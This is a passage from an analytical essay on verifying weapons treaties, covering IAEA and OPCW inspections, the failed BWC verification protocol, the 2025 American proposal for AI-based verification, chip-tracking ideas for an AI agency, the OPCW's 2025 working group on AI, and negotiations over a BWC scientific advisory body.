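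The Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India in 2008, at American urging, although India had kept its weapons and opened only its civilian sites to inspection. Supporters said that some inspection was better than none. But states that had given up the option of nuclear weapons to get the same trade had reason to question what they had gained by doing so.

Another weakness became clear after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found a large secret bomb programme in Iraq, where the IAEA had been regularly checking declared material. IAEA members responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that lets inspectors request more information and visit undeclared places at short notice, but each state decides whether to accept it.

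### Chemical plants

The negotiators of the CWC knew about Iraq's chemical weapons, and from the start the treaty gave inspectors a way to reach undeclared sites. But most of the OPCW's work concerns sites that members have declared. Each year governments report the plants that make, process or use more than certain amounts of the chemicals on the treaty's schedules. The third schedule covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk. Governments must declare a plant that produces more than 30 tonnes of one of these a year, and inspectors may visit a site that produces more than 200 tonnes. Governments also declare many plants that make other organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

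On a routine inspection, a small team arrives after a few days' notice, tours the plant and compares its records and equipment with the declaration. The inspectors may take samples, and they look for any sign of the most dangerous chemicals. The OPCW inspects industrial sites about 240 times in a normal year. Chemical companies in the United States and elsewhere helped design the system and held trial inspections in their own plants, partly because they expected that a treaty with clear rules would protect their trade.

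Any member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection of any site on that state's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state may still protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment, shutting down computers or letting the inspectors choose a few rooms at random.

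In the treaty's first 28 years, no member asked for such an inspection. A government that did so would have to make its suspicion public, perhaps reveal how it knew, and risk embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing. The other side might also demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but there is no way to tell. The longer governments leave the procedure unused, the more hostile the first request will look.

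### Why biology is harder

The BWC could have had inspectors from the beginning, but both the Soviet Union and the United States had strong reservations about intrusive visits when they negotiated the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification*. There are also practical reasons why nobody has copied the nuclear or chemical inspection system.

IAEA inspectors can weigh plutonium, but weighing a bacterial sample is less useful because bacteria multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour could, with enough food and space, produce about 280 trillion descendants in a day. A laboratory could keep a sample in a freezer, report it accurately, grow a dangerous amount over a weekend, and sterilise the vessel before an inspector arrived. Inspectors can still learn something from a stock list, but they can't compare what went in with what came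 out, as they would at a reactor.

The equipment is also ordinary. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that governments once considered restricting breweries because equipment that makes beer could also grow germs. He adds that verifying anything from a distance is difficult without the other state's consent. His example is the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, after satellite pictures and a soil sample seemed to link it to weapons. (The American claim was about an ingredient of nerve gas, not a germ.) The plant made medicines, and the public evidence that it made anything else has proved weak.

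An inspector on site could have looked inside, but companies have good reasons to dislike such visits. A drug manufacturer may have spent years breeding the strain of microbe that makes its product. An inspector who swabbed a fermenter could carry away the strain, or at least its genetic sequence, and a competitor who obtained it would save most of that work. Chemical plants have secrets too, but a sample of their product usually doesn't help anyone make more.

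Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some specialists increasingly believe true verification of the BWC may be impossible, because an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate work from a hidden weapons programme. Inspectors who monitor a country for several years have a better chance of telling them apart than those who make a single visit. In Iraq, UN inspectors kept asking what had happened to the growth medium that hospitals had not used, until the government admitted in 1995 that it had grown germs for weapons. But a victorious coalition had imposed those inspections on a defeated state, and few governments would voluntarily give inspectors such powers.

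### The protocol that failed

In 1991, BWC members asked a group of government experts to assess whether verification was technically possible. The group, nicknamed VEREX, met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures, from satellite surveillance to continuous on-site monitoring. It concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could make it harder to cheat unnoticed. Based on this finding, members opened talks in 1995 on a legally binding protocol.

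Six years later the chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text of about 200 pages. Members would declare their biological defence programmes, their most secure laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would visit randomly chosen declared sites and help members clear up questions about a declaration. It could also investigate a suspected violation if enough members of its governing council agreed. The text also provided for more cooperation under Article X, so a poor country that opened its laboratories could expect some help running them.

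On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told negotiators that the United States would not accept the draft protocol and that redrafting could not fix it. He said the visits would not catch a determined cheat, who could keep weapons work out of declared sites or clean up before a visit. He also argued that visits could expose American defences against germ weapons and the secrets of American drug companies, and he feared that other countries would use the protocol to attack export controls.

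Supporters of the text answered that nobody had promised certainty. A state that hid a weapons programme in a vaccine plant would have to file false declarations every year and keep its staff, records and purchases consistent with them. Each visit would give it another chance to make a mistake. Britain and several other countries had tried mock visits at commercial and research sites and thought companies could protect their secrets. Some supporters also complained that Washington was calling the visits too weak after American negotiators, encouraged by the drug industry, had spent years weakening them.

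Mahley's first two reasons, that the visits were too weak to catch a cheat and too intrusive for an honest company, could both be true despite seeming contradictory. A cheat can move the incriminating work elsewhere, but an honest company keeps its valuable strain in the main fermenter and has nowhere else to put it. Supporters had a better answer to the first objection, because even an imperfect visit forces a cheat to use a less convenient site.

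The United States may have had another reason to be nervous about declarations. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American officials had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial equipment, to see how easily a terrorist could do it. They had grown only harmless bacteria. Other governments might have believed this if the United States had told them about the plant, but were less likely to after reading about it in a newspaper.

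China, Cuba, Iran and Pakistan also objected to parts of the text, especially on export controls and the powers of investigators, but said much less about their objections than the United States did. Once the United States had refused, they no longer had to decide whether to sign. At the end of that year's review conference, the American delegation proposed closing down the negotiating group. Members never formally ended its mandate, but it has not met since.

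Later American governments kept to the same policy. The Obama administration left a verification protocol out of its strategy for the treaty, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* (2009) reported. In a 2018 statement that the United States (2021) has since filed with the UN, officials said they had re-examined the old talks and still thought a verification regime would not improve security. They would support practical, non-binding measures to build confidence. Legally binding measures would have to provide "reasonable confidence" that other states were complying with Articles I and II of the treaty, which forbid members to acquire biological weapons and require them to destroy any they have. This is a high standard, and the CWC's routine inspections might not meet it either.

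### President Trump's proposal

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (Trump 2025, *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*). He spoke about biological weapons for less than two minutes, linked them to risky experiments that he blamed for the Covid-19 pandemic, and did not say what the system would do. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

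The fullest explanation came on 15 December, at a lunchtime event in Geneva beside the annual meeting of BWC members. The official flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was already more modest than the president. It described AI and other technologies as having "the potential to contribute" to efforts at implementation, verification and enforcement. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, then listed some uses, as The Trench records:

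- helping governments to fill in their annual confidence-building returns
- flagging research that might be a problem
- watching supply chains and detecting an attack early
- investigating who was behind an attack
- screening orders for synthetic DNA

In his last paragraph, he called for new thinking about measures that might eventually lead to verification, but he did not connect verification with AI. The American delegation submitted no working paper. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how to check that such a system worked and how to keep people's confidence in it, the speakers avoided the questions.

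Most of the listed uses are sensible. A ministry with two overworked officials could probably complete a better return with software that finds and sorts the information. Companies that make DNA to order already use software to check orders against known dangerous sequences, and speakers at the UNIDIR dialogues that Lopez Conte describes thought such tools could inform a future verification mechanism. But none of these uses would let one government check another against its will.

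Fluegel thinks BWC members were wrong to focus on the proposal's technical weakness. In his view they should have treated the proposal as a rare sign of interest from a country that had resisted verification for decades, especially as Russia had called the idea "brilliant". He suggests that the United States could give poorer countries American AI tools for medical research and for their annual returns, which would meet some of its duties under Article X and gain customers for its technology. This exchange is quite attractive to both sides, but it provides access without inspection. It also leaves open why China or Iran would trust a system trained by an American company. Russia's praise did not commit it to anything, and on the day of DiNanno's speech it blocked the agenda of the members' meeting, which closed after one day instead of three.

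Lentzos (2025) was more hopeful about AI in her *Statement on Biological Weapons* to a General Assembly committee. But she wanted it combined with other off-site monitoring and with on-site work, since no single measure can ensure compliance. The VEREX experts reached much the same conclusion in 1993.

#### Two words in the draft

The draft report of the BWC Working Group would create another group, open to all members, to develop measures on compliance and verification. In the version that The Trench described in December 2025, these included "possible legally binding measures". The phrase came from the Working Group's mandate, which the United States had accepted in 2022. Because the measures are only "possible", the phrase does not commit any state to adopting them.

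On 17 August 2026 the American delegation nevertheless raised questions about it. CBW Events does not report what they were. The government's hesitation over binding rules is consistent with the American statement of 2018, though it may seem at odds with wanting to "enforce" the treaty. Washington may want a voluntary system that it designs and leads, without a duty to admit inspectors to its own laboratories. On the same day, India asked for any arrangement to apply equally and without discrimination to all members. It has long complained that the NPT allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members.

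The Dutch delegate who led the small group on verification told the full meeting on 20 August that members still disagreed about what the new group should discuss and whether any resulting arrangement could be binding. The next day he brought three short paragraphs that followed the structure of Article I, which he had tried not to make too prescriptive. The new group would discuss prohibited activities, then agents and toxins, including their quantities, and finally equipment and means of delivery. The chair asked delegates not to load the text with additions, and nobody objected, according to the United Nations transcript.

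The United States, Russia and Iran all provisionally accepted a list of verification subjects, which would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier. Accepting the list was easier because it only repeats what the treaty already bans. CBW Events recorded no agreement on whether the results could be legally binding, and delegates left that question for the final session in December.

### 504 suspicious laboratories

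A simple calculation shows what software could and could not do for the BWC. Suppose 10,000 laboratories worldwide report to a verification system, and five are secretly working on weapons. The software examines their purchases, publications and staff. It flags 90% of the violators but also 5% of the innocent laboratories.

On average, the software would flag 4.5 of the five violators (0.9 × 5) and about 500 of the 9,995 other laboratories (0.05 × 9,995). Because violators are so rare, fewer than one in a hundred of the 504 or so flagged laboratories would be doing anything wrong, even though the software classifies about 95% of all laboratories correctly.

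All of these numbers are invented, and 90% is probably too high. Engineers would need many examples of secret weapons laboratories to train and test the software, and they have very few. A government with a secret programme would also write the reports that the software analyses.

The list would still save inspectors a great deal of work. If they chose 504 laboratories at random, they would visit an average of only 0.25 violators, so the software makes each visit about 18 times as likely to reach one. Suppose inspectors visit every flagged laboratory, recognise 80% of the violators, and wrongly suspect 1% of the compliant ones.

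| | Violators | Innocent laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| All laboratories | 5 | 9,995 |
| Flagged by the software | 4.5 | about 500 |
| Still suspect after a visit | 3.6 | about 5 |

Nearly all the laboratories on the original list are innocent, but about two in five of those left after the visits are guilty. That is not enough to convict anybody, but governments could reasonably demand an explanation from nine laboratories. The real result might be worse, since whatever led the software to flag an innocent laboratory, such as an unusual purchase, might also make an inspector suspicious.

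The 504 visits are about twice as many as the OPCW makes to industry in a year, and BWC members would have to recruit every inspector. Without visits, each government could publish the names of only its rivals' flagged laboratories. Russia could have used such a list to support its accusations against laboratories in Ukraine. A system that flags laboratories but gives them no way to clear themselves could therefore reduce trust among members.

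### An atomic agency for AI

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most powerful AI systems would eventually need something like the IAEA. They described an authority that could inspect and test any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and limit how it was used. The following month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he favoured an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but noted that only governments could create one.

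Their case is strongest for hardware. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips. A few companies design nearly all of these chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the best ones. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and needs a lot of cooling, so it is hard to hide from satellites or the local power company. In these respects, the chips are more like uranium than germs are.

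In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way for inspectors to check how developers had trained their AI models. Governments would keep a register of advanced chips from the factory onwards. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training, in a form that kept the contents secret. Inspectors would later take some chips, read the records and ask the developer to account for them with its training data and code. They could then repeat small parts of the training to check the developer's account. The scheme is well thought out, but it needs features that most chips lack, and it depends on nobody having a large unregistered stock.

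Software is much harder to count than plutonium. An IAEA inspector may notice that plutonium is missing, but a trained model is a file that fits on a few hard drives, and a thief can copy it without removing the original. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Once a company has published an open-weight model, anyone can download it, and no inspector could find all the copies.

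Inspectors who count chips also learn little about what the chips are for. A data centre can switch from designing medicines to working on weapons within a day, so inspectors would again have to guess at intentions, as Oppenheimer and his colleagues feared in 1946. They could test a model for dangerous abilities, but a general model will have some of these whether or not its owner wants to use them. Many biological design tools are small enough to train without a giant data centre, so a limit set high enough to spare ordinary businesses would miss them.

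Lewis is sceptical for political reasons. He argues that nuclear agreements became possible because American and Soviet leaders had lived through the Second World War and been frightened by the Cuban missile crisis. He sees no such shared fear of AI, and thinks China and Russia are unwilling to discuss its risks seriously. Any agreement would need China, but he warns that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States. He recalls that in past arms talks it proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own. He would also keep the talks out of the UN and not let companies take part as equals, because each additional participant makes agreement harder.

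His account oversimplifies the history a little, because Baruch's plan stalled within a year and a half of Hiroshima, when fear of the bomb was fresh. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to open its territory to inspectors while the United States kept its nuclear lead. China could raise the same objection to inspectors in its data centres for as long as American companies have the stronger models. Supporters of an agency would have to offer China something in return, most obviously chips, which the United States restricts because it distrusts how China would use them.

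## Scientific advice attached to weapons treaties

Inspectors can look only for what they know how to recognise, whether in a data centre or a chemical plant. The OPCW's inspectors work mainly from lists of chemicals that diplomats agreed on in the early 1990s, and chemists have since found new compounds and new ways to make old ones. A 25-member Scientific Advisory Board advises the organisation on which of these discoveries matter. The BWC has no such board, and its member states have spent almost four years negotiating one.

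### The OPCW's board

The director-general of the OPCW must choose the board's members for their expertise in a relevant science. Article VIII of the CWC requires the director-general to consult member states first, and governments may propose names. Members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board advises the director-general, who then advises member states. Before each review conference, the director-general asks the board to report on scientific developments and then writes a reply for the delegates, such as *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023). A director-general who dislikes a recommendation can advise governments against it, but delegates can also read the board's reports, which are public.

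The board has little time. Its only session in 2024 lasted five days, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024). When a subject needs more attention, the director-general can consult the board and set up a temporary working group, which brings in outside specialists and has a list of questions and a deadline.

### The AI group of 2025

In 2012 the board noted the growth of chemical databases, and in 2018 it gave AI its own section in a report to that year's review conference. In July 2024 Fernando Arias, then director-general, announced a temporary working group on AI because the technology was changing quickly. That October, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference on AI in Rabat for 190 people from 46 member states. Participants stressed that AI's benefits should reach every region (OPCW, 2025).

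The group had 15 members from 14 states and worked throughout 2025. According to its final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they came from the board, universities, and chemical and technology companies. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of OPCW slides by Hotchkiss and Mousannif, also lists the armed forces. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a member of the board, chaired the group, with Hajar Mousannif as her deputy. Günter Povoden, an Austrian colonel who had chaired the full board in 2024, led one of the four subgroups.

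The members met in The Hague in April and September. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025), the June meeting took place in Shanghai, at an AI centre for cooperation between China and the other BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies. The members heard 26 presentations, including three from OPCW staff on their needs and constraints.

The EU and the United States paid for the group's work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. The United States and China rarely support the same study of AI. The group's purely advisory role may have helped it win support from both.

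Arias asked the group to cover six technical areas:

- planning how to make a chemical
- automated and remote laboratories
- organising and protecting data
- predicting the properties of chemicals and the signals by which instruments identify them
- combining readings from several sensors
- simulation and training

The members agreed on their findings by consensus, which is also the rule in Geneva. Consensus is easier for 15 specialists than for governments, because specialists do not have to justify concessions on wording to a ministry.

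#### Planning a synthesis

Chemists often plan how to make a complicated molecule by working backwards, a method called retrosynthesis. They identify two simpler molecules that would combine to form it, then do the same for each of those until they reach ingredients they can buy. AI tools trained on large databases of known reactions can now propose a whole route and suggest the conditions for each step.

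In the past, making a nerve agent required tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by running reactions that go wrong and learning to fix them. The group concluded that the new tools can make planning easier and faster for people with less of this skill. Some companies offer their tools with little or no check on who uses them, and anyone can run the open-source ones on their own computer.

This conclusion concerns planning only. A person with a good route still has to obtain the ingredients and equipment and carry out the steps without being poisoned, and the group acknowledged that these barriers have mattered too. In discussing synthesis, the group relied mostly on published reviews and on the drug company's experiment with toxic molecules, in which nobody made anything. A trial in which trained chemists planned and made harmless compounds of similar difficulty, half of them with AI tools,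 would show much better how far the tools lower the barrier.

#### Laboratories without chemists

The group distinguished between two kinds of automated laboratory. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots carry them out at the provider's site. In a self-driving laboratory, software also reads the results and chooses the next experiment. The think tank RAND has identified 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories, although the group noted that public information on their number is limited.

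Cloud laboratories are a problem for export officials and national authorities, who watch for unusual purchases of chemicals and equipment, because a customer might buy neither. The customer could design a molecule in one country and have a company in another make it from its own stock, so only a computer file would cross a border before the molecule was made.

Still, cloud laboratories might be easier for officials to supervise than ordinary ones, because there are few of them, the operator handles every sample, and the machines can record each instruction. The group recognised this possible advantage but said it depends on how companies design and run their systems. A careless operator might keep poor records, and a company that owned a self-driving laboratory would be recording its own activity.

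#### Reading the declarations

Members' declarations to the OPCW about their chemical industries come in several languages. The group recommended software that would turn old and new declarations into machine-readable text, translate them, and sort the figures into a searchable database. An expert would check and approve every record, and the system would keep the original and log every change.

This is probably the most useful of the group's ideas, though the least dramatic. With the figures in one database, software could look for inconsistencies, such as a country declaring far more exports of a chemical than its customer declares as imports. Often the explanation will be ordinary, such as different reporting rules or a shipment that left in December and arrived in January. The human check matters because a misplaced decimal point could otherwise make an honest government appear to be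 cheating.

### The recommendations

The group made 16 recommendations, and only the last calls for action by member states as well as the OPCW. Most of the others would have the OPCW follow new technology, hire data scientists or build tools for its own staff. The tools include a secure chatbot that could answer an inspector's technical questions and virtual training for accidents too dangerous to stage. None of the 16 would add a chemical to the schedules or change what governments must declare. According to Hotchkiss and Mousannif, the group kept to technical questions and left the political ones to the director-general and the member states.

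#### Companies that sell the software

The group wants the OPCW to keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical syntheses, especially tools that anyone can use. Officials would then tell the companies about the CWC and encourage them to check their customers and block dangerous requests.

The OPCW can only persuade, since it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. Persuasion may still work with a company that has never thought about chemical weapons, as Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had not before the Swiss invitation in 2021. It is less promising for open-source tools, because developers cannot check who is using their software once people have downloaded it. The list, or at least its entries on unguarded platforms, would also have to stay confidential, because it could help people find platforms where they would not be checked.

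#### Signs of misuse

Another recommendation is for a list of warning signs that national authorities could use. The group suggested four possible ones:

- someone acquires or makes toxic chemicals, or new variants of them, without a legitimate reason
- a user sends unusual queries to a synthesis platform
- a user hides behind an anonymous connection when asking about sensitive chemicals
- someone rapidly develops new ingredients for a later synthesis

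Suppose a software company's customer uses an anonymous connection to ask how to make a close relative of a nerve agent. He might be planning a murder, or he might work for a firm that makes detectors and hides its searches from competitors. The software company sees only his question, and a chemical supplier sees only his purchases. A national authority could tell the two cases apart much more easily with both pieces of information, but drug companies regard the molecules they are working on as valuable secrets and would resist handing over their searches.

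The group proposed workshops with experts from member states to develop the list, and thought the OPCW should keep revising it. It would be sensible to publish the general signs but keep the precise thresholds private, so that someone planning misuse could not stay just below them.

#### Searching for unlisted weapons

The group also wants OPCW staff to consider using these tools to explore chemicals that resemble known weapons. Thousands of these may be similarly lethal but not on any list. Staff could also use the software to look for ways to make known agents from uncontrolled ingredients. Laboratories could then prepare tests for the most worrying chemicals before anyone used them as weapons.

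The difficulty is that the OPCW would be creating a collection of weapon designs that its own rules do not cover. A secure computer would reduce the risk of theft, but some members might not want an international organisation to hold such a file at all. It would also be unclear what the OPCW should do if it discovered a dangerous chemical. Adding the chemical to a public schedule would alert weapons designers as well as inspectors, a concern that also helped keep Western governments quiet about Novichoks.

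#### Twinning

The last recommendation is "twinning", which would pair a state that has advanced AI skills with one that has few. The two states would exchange training, technical help and advice on using AI safely, and OPCW staff would help arrange the partnerships.

Twinning could be more useful to a small ministry than a general course, because its officials would have particular people to call when their software failed. It also gives developing countries a reason to support the rest of the programme. But it depends on enough advanced states volunteering, and the BWC's database has attracted far more requests for help than offers. Donors would probably also choose partners they already liked, so a country under sanctions might wait a long time for a twin.

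### Welcomes and unpaid bills

The OPCW announced the AI report on 11 March 2026, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*. Emerging technologies were on the agenda that week at a meeting of its Executive Council, the 41 member states that oversee the organisation between annual conferences. Attas (2026), in *Statement of the European Union*, welcomed the work on behalf of the EU and 13 other European and neighbouring states. Rampling, in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, welcomed the board's recommendations on behalf of Britain.

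Britain has since connected the subject to a larger reform. In October the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* asked members to use the 2028 review conference to update verification in light of new technology. In November Britain's delegate told the annual conference that AI could help with verification but might also alter the risk of proliferation, and that the OPCW "must anticipate those changes rather than react to them", according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. The speech was mostly about Russia, Syria, Sudan and money, and did not mention the AI group or any of its recommendations.

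What happens to the recommendations may depend on money. Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat who succeeded Arias in July, told the same conference that members had failed to pay about 20 million euros in 2026, roughly a quarter of the budget. She had asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December while it reviewed its plans for 2027, according to *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS.

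Data scientists, secure computers and virtual training will have to compete with inspections for money. Britain supported a revised budget for 2027 that would bring industrial inspections back up to 241 a year. A government that has to choose between inspections and a chatbot will reasonably choose inspections. The case for funding software for the declarations is stronger, because it might help officials decide which sites to visit, but it would take years to build and the savings would come later.

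### The body proposed for the BWC

The OPCW already had a director-general, a secretariat and a board when AI became urgent. BWC members have to design their scientific body from scratch, and any one of them can object to any part of the draft.

If member states wanted advice on proteins designed with AI, a Review Group open to all of them would discuss the subject first, and a smaller Reporting Committee of experts would then study it in more depth. If the committee lacked the necessary specialists, the mechanism could set up a working group for a fixed period, much as the OPCW does. The Review Group would report to member states every year, and each review conference would receive a compilation of five years' reports.

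Negotiators call this combination of an open meeting and a small committee a hybrid. The committee drafts the technical report, which more than a hundred delegations could not do together. Governments without a seat on the committee might ignore its conclusions, so the open meeting lets every government hear the evidence and ask questions.

| | OPCW board | Proposed BWC mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 25 experts chosen by the director-general | A Review Group open to all members and a small Reporting Committee of experts |
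| Who receives the advice | The director-general, who advises members | Member states, through the Review Group |
| Temporary groups | Set up by the director-general after consulting the board | Allowed for a fixed period |
| Regular reports | After each session and before each review conference | Every year, with a compilation every five years |

Delegates in a small group led by Pakistan settled much of this in August 2026. Some had wanted a report every year, while others wanted only the five-yearly review conference to consider reports. According to CBW Events, the compromise gives something to both sides. By the end of the week, delegates had also agreed on the subjects the Review Group would discuss and on how to replace a member of the Reporting Committee who leaves early. Members would choose the replacement at an informal meeting, which saves the cost of a formal one.

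### The trial in Trieste

Scientists had tested the idea two years earlier. On 27 and 28 February 2024, the InterAcademy Partnership brought 38 people from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy, to act as the small committee and discuss AI. A larger online meeting in November 2023 had acted as the open group. The vice-chairs in Trieste came from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, the United States and Switzerland, and one of the rapporteurs was from the Pasteur Institute of Iran.

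The participants judged protein-design software immediately relevant to the BWC because someone could use it to design toxins. They proposed that a temporary working group study it. They also wanted a short guide to AI for diplomats and thought AI should be a permanent agenda item for any real advisory body. They knew of no reported attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI, and pointed out that someone still has to turn AI's digital designs into a physical substance in a laboratory.

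The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* expresses more doubt than the OPCW's group did that automation reduces the need for skill. It says that a robotic laboratory needs people who can program and repair it, so some scientists have to learn new skills. This is true for anyone who owns such a laboratory, but it is less reassuring about cloud laboratories, where the provider employs the engineers and the customer only has to write instructions.

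One of their findings soon went out of date. In February 2024 the participants said that one limit of biological design tools was that protein design did not extend to more complex systems such as viruses. Nineteen months later the Stanford and Arc Institute team reported its AI-designed bacteriophages, though these viruses infect only bacteria. The participants had warned that current limits might not last, but a review conference that relied on a single report every five years could easily have used the older finding, which is a good argument for annual reports.

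The trial showed that scientists from very different countries can discuss AI and biology for two days and produce a clear summary. It was a much weaker test of the politics, because the academies invited the participants, nobody could attribute remarks to a speaker, and the group did not try to write recommendations. A real committee would include experts nominated by governments, and its conclusions might affect what those governments could buy or sell.

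The second step of the trial also added less than one might hope. The discussions in Trieste raised many of the same points as the online meeting in November. The organisers took this as a sign of how broad and complex the subject was, but it might equally mean that the question was too broad for a small committee to improve on the first discussion. A narrower question, such as whether current software can design a working toxin, would have been a better test than the general question of how AI affects biosecurity and cooperation.

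### Choosing and trusting the experts

The OPCW's director-general can choose a balanced scientific advisory board and take responsibility for the choice. The BWC has no equivalent official, so its members are negotiating who should sit on a scientific advisory committee and how it should work.

On 18 August 2026 Niger asked that the choice of experts reflect "equitable geographical representation", where the draft had only "due reflection" of equitable geographical "distribution". Niger's delegate said that representation should be an actual result and not just an aspiration. Many delegations agreed, but the United States did not join them, possibly because the disputed passage also dealt with gender, and the Trump administration has opposed language on gender in other UN texts. The wording remained open.

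Most leading specialists in AI and biology work in a few rich countries, so a committee chosen only for its members' publications would come largely from those countries. Its members might understand protein design but know very little about running a disease laboratory with an unreliable power supply. In Trieste, a speaker from the University of Pretoria described how South Africans use AI to monitor pests. A committee without members who know about such uses could easily underestimate the harm a restriction would cause. A strict regional quota, however, might exclude the one person who understands a new method. A temporary working group could include that person, which makes a quota for the main committee easier to accept.

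Regional balance also costs money, because an expert who cannot afford the flight to Geneva represents a country on the committee but cannot contribute to its work. Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Britain and the EU paid for thirty-three experts from developing countries to attend the August talks.

Delegates have long agreed that the experts should act as individuals, but not on what to do about an expert who hides a conflict of interest, such as shares in a company that sells synthetic DNA. Some feared that declarations of interest would have little effect without a penalty, and someone asked whether the state that nominated the expert should share the blame. Guthrie, who has served on such committees, argues in the CBW Events reports that the risk to their reputation and future funding is enough to make experts take declarations seriously. He is probably right about a professor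 who hopes for more appointments, but that risk would do less to restrain a government scientist whose employer had told her what to say, because her career would depend on pleasing the employer.

It is also still undecided what role consensus should play. If every member of the Reporting Committee had to approve every sentence, one expert acting on his government's instructions could remove a finding that embarrassed it. The OPCW's AI group agreed on everything, but it avoided political questions, and no state's export permissions depended on its answers. The BWC committee could publish a dissenting opinion beside the majority's when its experts disagreed. Readers would then learn what the dispute was about, and no single expert could suppress the rest of the report.

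### Whether governments act on advice

The record of the OPCW's board is the best evidence available on what a BWC body might achieve. Some of its advice has clearly changed the organisation. For example, after an earlier temporary group recommended more work on education, the OPCW set up a permanent advisory board on it. Changes in what governments do are harder to find and even harder to attribute to scientific advice.

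One possible case concerns drugs that act on the brain. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of anaesthetics into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. The board later warned that, in aerosol form, such drugs have only a small margin between an incapacitating dose and a lethal one. In December 2021, CWC members voted, over Russian opposition, that using these aerosols for law enforcement is inconsistent with the treaty. The board's advice gave supporters of the decision a technical argument that opponents found hard to answer. But Australia, Switzerland and the United States had campaigned for the decision for years, so the advice was at most one of its causes.

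Toxins are a more recent example. In 2021 and 2022, a temporary group studied how laboratories should identify them, and in 2026 the Executive Council unanimously decided to strengthen the OPCW's ability to do so. By then, Britain had said that Russia had probably killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin found in certain frogs. This accusation may have done as much as the scientists' report to persuade governments that they needed the laboratories.

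The Novichok agents show how little a board can do when governments keep information from it. In its report for the 2013 review conference, the board wrote that it did not know enough to comment on whether Novichoks existed. Several governments knew that they existed, and some of those governments had experts on the board. The treaty's member states added the agents to its schedules only after the Salisbury attack.

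In these cases, advice helped governments that already wanted to act, and an attack or accident usually had more influence on the timing. This modest record may understate the board's value. A government that drops a plan after reading a warning has no reason to announce it, and inspectors who know what to look for may deter a violation that nobody hears about.

Independence makes advice more credible, but governments are more likely to follow advice from people they helped choose. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change handles this by letting governments approve its summaries line by line. They find it hard to disown a summary they have approved, but a single delegation can hold up a sentence it dislikes. At the OPCW, member states instead appoint the director-general, who chooses the scientists on its advisory board. That has worked reasonably well, perhaps partly because the board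 has mostly avoided questions that bitterly divide its members' governments.

A scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) could not easily avoid disputes over export controls. If its experts reported that a new DNA synthesiser made it much easier to build a virus, exporting countries would have a reason to refuse to sell the machine. If they reported that any competent laboratory could already build one with older machines, Cuba or Iran could cite the report when complaining about a refused licence. Governments on both sides therefore have reason to seek influence over the experts, even if they also want to know the answer.

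### The draft before its last session

The science mechanism is one part of the Working Group's draft report. The chair marks text in green when delegates approve it in a formal meeting and in yellow when they agree on it only informally. On 18 August 2026, he said 90.6% of the text was green. After the session, the Implementation Support Unit calculated that 93.5% was green or yellow.

The second figure also includes text that delegates have approved only informally, so it may not show progress on the first. Delegates can withdraw informal approval. On the opening day, the chair, Ambassador Meyer, tried to turn the yellow paragraphs green, but a delegation objected to the first one, and several others then met objections too. Meyer asked delegates why they took part in informal consultations if they would not stand by the results. He closed the day early after telling them to go home and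 think about whether they wanted to be serious.

The rest of the week went better. On the last day, Iran and the United States both asked for more time to consider a text on confidence-building measures. Delegates approved it that afternoon, which completed the section. The remaining disputes include sanctions, outside contributions to the trust fund, legally binding verification and the role of consensus. Delegates also disagree about how much power to give the annual meeting of member states, which affects both new mechanisms.

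Only the five working days of the December session remain. CBW Events reports that the vast majority of delegations broadly support the draft, but notes that some earlier talks failed because negotiators left too much for the final days. Iranian and Russian ministers met a week before the August session and promised to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. That may make it harder for the chair to win over either of these frequent objectors separately.

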